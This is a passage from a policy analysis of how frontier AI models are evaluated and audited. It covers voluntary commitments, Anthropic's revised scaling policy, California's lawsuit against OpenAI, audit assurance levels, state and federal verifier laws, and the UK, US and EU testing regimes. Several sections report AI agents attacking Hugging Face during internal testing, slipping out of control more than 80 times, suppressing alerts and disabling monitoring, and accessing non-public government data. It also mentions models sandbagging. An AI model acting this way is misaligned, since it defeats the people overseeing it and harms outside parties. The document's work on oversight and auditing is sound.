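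These numbers measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence scored zero, even though most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. Companies that make no images or audio automatically got credit for labelling AI-generated images and audio. The scores also do not measure whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. But a promise provides little assurance if the public cannot tell whether it was kept, so Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a way to verify them.

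The safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit have a similar problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. More worryingly, they found many commitments too vague to tell what a company would do or whether it had kept its word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the frameworks are the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations currently use, but they differ widely in scope and enforceability.

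### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's policy used to contain an unusually clear commitment, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Some safeguards that Anthropic had presented as its own obligations, including protecting model weights from theft by states, became recommendations for the whole industry.

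The pledge had never been absolute. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover a competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund observe that many people thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

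Anthropic's main justification was that a company that pauses alone falls behind. Less careful developers could then take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also doubted that one company could provide the safeguards needed for much more capable models. It cited a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

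Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Williams and Freund mention that Anthropic identified another problem. If crossing a threshold triggers a pause, the developer has an incentive not to admit that it has crossed one.

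In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised more transparency. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report assessing the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards, about three months early. Anthropic set the goal, compared the system's findings with those of outside hackers and judged the result. Outside review of the Risk Reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances, although since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance structure, has been able to request it.

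Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first but came to see it more positively, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. They concluded that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow in practice. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider any developer's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but outsiders cannot rely on a pause that is entirely at the company's discretion.

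Anthropic's reasons for the change seem to damage the case for voluntary evaluation more than the change itself does. If even a company that wants strong safeguards cannot maintain them while its competitors go without, then the most demanding safeguards probably require a rule that applies to everyone. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

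### California sues OpenAI

Voluntary testing can also create risks for people who never agreed to take part. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over July's attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about safety. It wants the court to order the company to change its practices, impose civil penalties and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged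 Safety Failures*.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were necessarily cyberattacks. The office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, so the company may not have volunteered the number.

The state also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The voluntary arrangements leave a gap here, because the Accord's four steps set no deadline for telling a foreign government that a model has entered its systems. Unless that government notices the intrusion or has a law requiring disclosure, it depends on the developer to tell it.

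In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

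Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. He cites its disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. When disclosure is voluntary, companies have an incentive to publish less, because their opponents can use what they publish in court. A legal duty to report incidents would weaken that incentive by making every developer disclose them.

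### Pauses that no law required

Defenders of voluntary evaluation can reply that developers have also sacrificed development time without a law forcing them to. OpenAI paused some training and delayed larger runs after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed pre-training, the first major stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and said it had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was substantial when leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

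Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, to guard against models improving their successors without human involvement.

It is unclear how much this restraint hurt Anthropic. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic may still lose revenue or part of its lead, but the rise in its shares makes the pause weaker evidence that a company will put safety first when investors object.

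Amodei also argues that good practices spread through competition. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this mechanism but replies that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards more powerful AI, and that its own standards remain "woefully inadequate".

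Voluntary practice has also produced some useful disclosures. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its own policy and reported that one round of evaluations had been three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. An outsider would have struggled to discover either problem. Newer disclosures are weaker evidence of goodwill because the law has begun to call for them. Williams and Freund find that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly matches what California law and the EU's code of practice now call for from developers.

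In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary steps towards principles that he wants legislators to adopt. He proposes mandatory risk assessments and testing by government agencies or licensed private organisations, and would let regulators block a model's release or even its internal use. Anthropic decided for itself when to pause and for how long, and its competitors were free to keep training.

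## The case for independent private evaluators

Supporters of independent private evaluators agree with developers that good tests need inside knowledge and that some results should stay secret. But financial auditors also learn a company's secrets and keep them, and they have no product to launch. Supporters think specialised bodies could check AI developers in much the same way, as long as governments supervise those bodies.

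Brundage and colleagues argue in detail for independent private evaluators in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They think a close-knit team can dismiss its own doubts about a model, while an outsider is more likely to raise them. Developers also have a conflict of interest. The company that wants to release a model quickly also decides whether it is too dangerous to release, and its safety staff may be pressured to narrow their tests or approve the model early. Brundage and colleagues treat the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

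Their evidence from AI itself is thinner. The British and American AI institutes found safety problems in models, and the developers dealt with these problems before release. This suggests that outside testing helps, but those testers worked for governments rather than private organizations.

Brundage and colleagues nevertheless doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as quickly as the models change. They also worry about concentrating power, since governments will already have a central role through regulation, enforcement and national security policy. But they don't trust private auditors to regulate themselves either, so they want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence, accredit or supervise them, and penalise negligent or misleading audits. The system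 would be "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", much like the auditing of company accounts.

Audits could also reward careful developers. Customers may be unable to tell a developer that spends heavily on safety from one that only claims to. A credible audit would help business customers, governments and insurers tell them apart. But if only some developers take part, the responsible ones bear the costs while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. Some of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models or test products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they would probably benefit if governments took their advice.

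### Auditing the company as well as its models

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as the use of deep, secure access to verify specific claims, such as that a developer ran a certain test before release, and to evaluate the developer's systems and practices against a standard. The standard could come from the law, the company's own policy or industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. The California and New York laws on frontier AI leave out social harms.

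The paper proposes auditing whole companies because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the company that made it. It calls this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor may examine the flagship product while the company runs a riskier research model, with wider permissions, internally. The company may later loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool, so that the finding no longer applies. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it as part of software that chains many actions together. A company can also defend its public service well but leave its model weights exposed elsewhere, so that a thief could take them and run the model without the company's safeguards.

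The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal test at OpenAI, so an auditor who had examined only the company's released products could have correctly praised their safeguards and still missed the danger.

Auditors would therefore look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. A company's records of its computing use can point to a large, unannounced training run. Knowing who wrote a safety document and what incentives they had helps an auditor decide how much to trust it.

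### Four levels of assurance

How much an outsider can rely on an audit depends on what the auditor saw and for how long. Brundage and colleagues grade this with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which is separate from how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude, with high assurance, that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

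An AAL-1 audit usually takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one AI system. The auditors query several versions of the model from outside, and can switch off the filters that normally block some inputs and outputs. They can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company supplies a limited set of internal information and makes written statements, which the auditors largely take on trust. At the end, they might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They could have missed an ability that takes skill to elicit, or a project that the company hid.

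An AAL-2 audit takes months and relies mainly on evidence that the auditors gather themselves. They get partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing records, and interviews with staff in several departments. They also see the company's full safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe. They rerun some of the company's tests, look for sandbagging (where a model deliberately performs below its ability), and check that the model they examined is the one the company offers. With this access, they could report that they had reproduced the company's capability results and that the company had followed its own release procedure. They could catch a company that had cherry-picked favourable results, but they would still have to assume that their samples were representative and that nobody was actively deceiving them.

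AAL-3 replaces the one-off audit with several years of oversight. Auditors have full access to the models and can question all relevant staff and examine any system or decision. Automated monitoring tracks models' behaviour, releases and computing use, and a certificate lapses when something important changes. Auditors could then state that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Funding for an audit at this level would have to come from someone other than the developer.

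AAL-4 is for cases where a company might be trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would monitor the company continuously, inspect facilities without warning, and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, destroying them if necessary. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. The auditors could confirm that a developer had kept to agreed restrictions on tuning models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. According to the paper, verifying cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety might require this level.

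In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They recommended that level as the minimum for frontier AI in general, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and, if significant investment began soon, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

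The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 mostly catch mistakes and sloppy work, and only the higher levels are designed to catch deliberate deception. The audits possible when the paper appeared could therefore give little reassurance to an outsider who suspected a developer of lying.

### Regulatory markets

Auditors also need a demanding standard to check against. A developer can write one that suits its own interests, while a legislature may write one that is soon out of date. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic try to avoid both problems with a proposal they first circulated in December 2019.

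Hadfield and Clark describe a "technical deficit" and a "democratic deficit". Legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. Industry standards bodies can do it for them, but then private companies make choices about values, such as how much risk society should accept in exchange for faster innovation. Hadfield and Clark think those choices belong to institutions that answer to voters.

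In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome and private firms work out how to achieve it. The outcome could be a number, such as how often a bank's systems approve fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. To become a private regulator, a firm applies for a licence and shows that its methods achieve the outcome. Companies in the regulated industry must buy regulatory services from a licensed firm. The government audits the private regulators and sets rules to keep them competitive and honest.

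A private regulator would do more than an auditor. It could write detailed requirements, monitor whether its clients follow them and penalise those that don't. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, a private banking regulator builds machine-learning tools and requires banks to let it sample their transactions automatically. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage investment in tools like these, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build. They accept that regulatory markets would not work or be appropriate everywhere.

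### How a licensed verifier would work

Independent verification organisations, or IVOs, are private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers. California created a legal framework for them in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called the framework the first of its kind in the United States. The bill gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), so most of the system does not exist yet.

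A body that wants to become an IVO will have to give the agency evidence of its qualifications and describe the tests, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but it may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

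SB 813 leaves the choice of tests largely to the IVO. A discussion draft of a federal bill, published in June 2026, was more specific about the verifier's role. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis prepared for a July hearing, the draft would have required large developers to hire an IVO twice a year and give it prompt access to unredacted materials, staff and records. The IVO would have checked whether the developer was complying with the law and whether its safety framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate.

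Under California's SB 813, an IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any changes to its governance and funding, but it need not report what it found about any particular model. The federal draft would have sent audit results to CAISI, the American AI institute, which would have published summaries of the combined findings and could have referred problems to the Attorney General.

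An IVO can lose its status in either system. California's agency has to write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. These must take account of failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. The federal draft let CAISI suspend or revoke licences.

An earlier version of SB 813 came closer to a regulatory market. It would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards and required IVOs to be able to verify that a system's level of risk was appropriate. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have expertise in every field in which people use AI. The enacted law has no commission, and it asks IVOs to assess risks but does not require them to decide whether those risks are acceptable. California will have a way to recognise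 qualified IVOs, but developers will not have to hire one.

### What the laws and bills require

CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a second bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It sets up a public registry of AI auditors, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules. Illinois had already gone further on 6 July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the audits start a year later.

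The federal draft became the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It applies stricter rules to "very large" developers. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the threshold at $5 billion in revenue, while BillTrack50 indicates that development spending counts too.

| Measure | Who is covered | What the check covers | Who receives a report | What can follow from failure |
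|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | Auditors seeking IVO status | The auditor's expertise, methods and independence | The state agency and the Legislature | The IVO loses its status |
| California AB 1405 (law) | From 2029, anyone selling audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state AI law | The company's internal controls | The audited company | The auditor loses its registration, and the agency may refer the case to the Attorney General |
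| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ computing operations | Compliance with the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, and internal controls | The developer; the public and state authorities get redacted copies | The auditor reports the deviations and recommends improvements |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large frontier developers, with IVO assessments for very large ones | Whether the safety framework is adequate | CAISI, in the June draft | The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |

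The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that passed the state Senate, the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decides how to respond when a model reaches them. The auditor then determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including by following its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it. The Act gives auditors access to the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but does not expressly require them to test a model.

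The FRONTIER Act tries to close this gap for the largest developers. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, explains that IVOs would assess whether a developer's framework is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk if followed properly. This is much harder to assess than whether the developer kept its word, and it matters more to a foreign government deciding whether to rely on an audit. But because the bill leaves the detailed methods to the IVOs, the value of an assessment would depend heavily on the quality of the IVO.

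In Illinois, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally describe and justify the redactions. Even state officials who ask for the report get a redacted version. Anthropic has proposed a stronger arrangement, in which the evaluator would publish its own review and say whether the redactions were appropriate.

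If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the law could soon override the Illinois audit requirement. According to BillTrack50, the bill preempts state laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, prefers uniform standards to separate rules in fifty states, according to a statement from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor. A single federal audit would be simpler for developers and for other countries, but if that audit proved too weak, states could no longer set stricter rules.

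OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. Their support makes sense if each believes it can bear stricter checks only if competitors face them too, which was part of Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause pledge. In California, trade associations opposed SB 813 and AB 1405, while Fathom, the non-profit that campaigns for outside verification, sponsored SB 813. The federal draft set a penalty of $1 million per violation, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the draft's auditing regime.

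### Lenient verifiers

If developers can choose between licensed verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being easy to satisfy. Fathom answers that the FRONTIER Act would hold all of them to one public standard and let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work "does not hold up in the field". Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

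These measures would probably catch some bad verifiers, but the threat of revocation works best where failures are common enough to count. A government could compare fraud rates at banks that use different private regulators, but engineered pandemics are too rare for it to compare AI verifiers this way. A lenient verifier's clients might look as safe as everyone else's until a disaster. Near misses and repeat audits by a second team provide some earlier evidence. Financial auditing has more evidence and much longer experience, yet Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it has continued to struggle with conflicts of interest since the reforms that followed the Enron scandal.

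### Too few evaluators

A law may also require audits before there are enough people to do them. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent", with neither comprehensive standards nor enough resources for complex audits. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which may offer little guidance on how to audit a frontier developer.

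The California committee's analysis concluded from the same letter that the main obstacle was instead the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, which standards they must apply, and how to ensure that they are independent and competent. On this view, the shortage is a reason to start registering auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors at different levels and letting a lead auditor hire specialists in areas such as biology or security. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, monitor whether there are enough verifiers.

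There will probably be few mandatory audits at first, because the Illinois law applies only to developers with large models and large revenues. Cost is also unlikely to be the main constraint, since a $1 million AAL-2 audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer at the Illinois threshold. But with so few clients in the market, each would be very valuable to its auditor, as Enron was to Arthur Andersen. An auditor that also works in other industries would depend less on any one client, though it might know less about frontier models.

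### Legal cover for developers

Another worry is that a developer could use a certificate to defend itself after its model caused harm. Brundage and colleagues present part of this as a benefit, because an audit can help a company show that it took reasonable care. Developers might be more willing to pay for audits that helped them in court, but a weak audit could then protect a careless company.

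SB 813 takes a middle position. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. A court can therefore give more weight to months of investigation than to a brief review of the company's own documents. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the federal draft included a liability shield for the IVOs themselves. Such a shield might attract more firms to a small market, but it would also give IVOs one less reason to be careful.

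The best protection against misleading certificates may be to require auditors to disclose what they could not check. AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to describe the limits of its work, including anything in scope that it did not assess and any important gaps in its access. A judge who reads that description will know better how much the audit proves. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it, so customers and foreign governments may see only the company's claim that it passed.

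## The case for testing by governments

Even if a private auditor warns that a model is dangerous, only a government can order the developer to keep it off the market. People who want governments to do the testing want the evidence to go to those with the power to act on it. They also argue that a public body answers to voters instead of shareholders and may have classified information about terrorists and hostile states.

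According to the AI Security Institute, evaluators need a detailed account of how someone could cause harm before they can design a realistic test, and that account often depends on highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. The institute also thinks governments should have a significant role in setting the thresholds at which a capability calls for action, a role that 27 countries and the European Union recognised at the Seoul summit. Under their own safety frameworks, developers set those thresholds themselves.

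### Three jobs for a government

A government can examine AI models through an AI institute, a regulator or a security agency. An AI institute tests models that developers agree to provide and gives advice. A regulator can demand evidence from a developer and punish it for refusing, even if the regulator runs no tests. A security agency looks for threats to the state and usually keeps its methods and results secret.

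The government's role in safety testing varies across other American industries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration leaves clinical trials to drug companies but sets the framework for them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, complains that AI has no equivalent.

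A government could therefore regulate frontier models well without being especially good at testing them. It could also employ excellent testers who have no power to act on their findings, which is roughly Britain's position.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Developers give the UK institute access voluntarily, because no British law requires them to submit a model before release. The institute focuses on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It also tests models after release, partly to see how they behave in use and partly to create a baseline for judging later ones.

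Developers usually leave little time for testing before a release, so the institute designed three tiers of tests. The lightest tier is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as devising new attacks on the safeguards. A large jump in capability calls for full expert red-teaming and possibly a human uplift study, which can take several weeks.

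The AI Security Institute described this as an ideal it was working towards. The first tier is the weak point, because if a cheap test misses a danger, evaluators will not run the more thorough tests that might have found it. The institute treats the reliability of the cheaper tests as an open question.

Developers get an independent check of their claims, as well as feedback they can use before release, for example on attacks that got past a model's safeguards. The British government gets early warning of capabilities it may have to defend against. The institute publishes some of its results, including those from tests of hacking on simulated networks, and anyone can use Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations.

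The institute does not certify models as safe, and its account of its methods shows why. Its staff cannot be sure they have found everything a model can do, and they admitted they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to be close. Testing directly whether a model could help cause a catastrophe would be dangerous, so they use safer substitutes that may be misleading. They found that models' performance varies a lot between areas of hacking, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence of poor performance in the others. Findings can also go out of date when a model or its tools change.

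A certificate would have to cover all of this, whereas a test shows what one team got a model to do under certain conditions. Testing has improved since the institute wrote its explanation, before February 2025, but many of the same problems affected the 2026 tests of Astra and Mythos 5.1, so the institute's caution still seems right.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The American institute, CAISI, has also relied on agreements with developers. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, giving the government access to unreleased models from all five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

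By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. CAISI could therefore combine secret knowledge with deep access to the models without a new law, as long as the companies were willing.

Hatheway doubts that this amounts to independent testing. She points out that CAISI calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, depends on voluntary agreements and mostly examines national security risks. Like a private evaluator, CAISI has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, though its description of itself does not show that it has softened any findings.

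### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that put security agencies in charge of a new testing process. The order does not mention CAISI. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the process, in consultation with other parts of the government.

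The process begins when a developer asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies as a "covered frontier model". The agencies use classified benchmarks to measure the model's advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then consults other officials and decides whether the model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners, who are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

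The definition depends entirely on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days of government access also come before release to trusted partners, and public release may come some time later, so a developer could keep changing the model and its safeguards after the government's access ended.

The order does not require companies to take part, and it rules out using the process as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Earlier drafts were tougher. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, one would have made vetting mandatory and another gave the government 90 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nevertheless describes the result as a voluntary framework with mandatory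 implications. For example, a company that hopes to sell to the government may find it awkward to decline.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders could not tell what the agencies had agreed to do if a test went badly.

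CAISI became much less visible, though it kept testing internally. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials had told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements and to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

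### What binds an American developer

CAISI's agreements, the June framework and the White House Accord are all federal arrangements, and none of them legally requires a company to submit a model for testing. State laws do impose some duties, including the Illinois audits that begin in 2028.

The federal government can still stop a model by other means. Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). On 1 July, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had given permission and that users should soon get the models back.

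Export controls therefore had a much bigger immediate effect than the voluntary testing process was designed to have. But they are a crude substitute for safety regulation, because they restrict who may receive a technology and do not in themselves require developers to pass a safety test or hand over their results.

In October, Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It began work in mid-October by telling AI companies to report incidents and warning them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

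That warning did not create a legal duty. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards. The Force must report to Trump within 120 days, by February 2027. Its report will also cover standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation.

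So far the Force's public role has been to coordinate and advise, not to test models. Its members attended the December meeting on the Accord's deadlines, CNA reported, but those deadlines are voluntary. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the Force had no durable strategy backed by legislation. Trump created the Force, and a later president could presumably abolish it just as easily.

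### The European Union's power to demand evidence

The European Union has gone further than Britain or the American federal government in requiring developers to produce evidence. Its AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Illinois law.

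Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The article does not require an outside evaluator, and the Act's introductory recitals refer to internal or independent external testing. A developer could therefore meet the evaluation requirement with its own staff if their work was good enough.

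The expectation of outside evaluation comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, while other developers must show compliance another way.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to doing its own tests. There are two exceptions:

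- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The developer must understand the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not open up materially different routes to harm or score meaningfully higher on quick tests of the relevant capabilities. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would be expected to increase the risk.
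- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

EU rules call for outside evaluation of frontier models in some cases but not all. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice normally needs an outside evaluator when a new model may be riskier than its predecessors. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has no such explicit duty, though the Commission could still decide that its internal tests don't meet the AI Act's requirements.

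The first exception could matter a lot. Anthropic classified Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1, and a developer could use a similar comparison to argue that a new model needs no outside evaluation. The Code's conditions require more than declaring two models alike, but the developer makes the first judgment. The second exception depends on the supply of evaluators, which is small.

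Signatories send their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They also send a Model Report on each model, normally by the time they release it in the EU. The report covers the developer's evaluations and safeguards and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It includes any available reports from external evaluators, or a justification for not using them. The public may get only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

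Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or by other means. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including on a developer that refuses access for an evaluation.

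A developer still does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so this is not a licensing system. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. But the law lets a public body demand access to a model when the developer is unwilling to give it, a power the UK institute and CAISI lack.

### Chinese developers and state-affiliated testers

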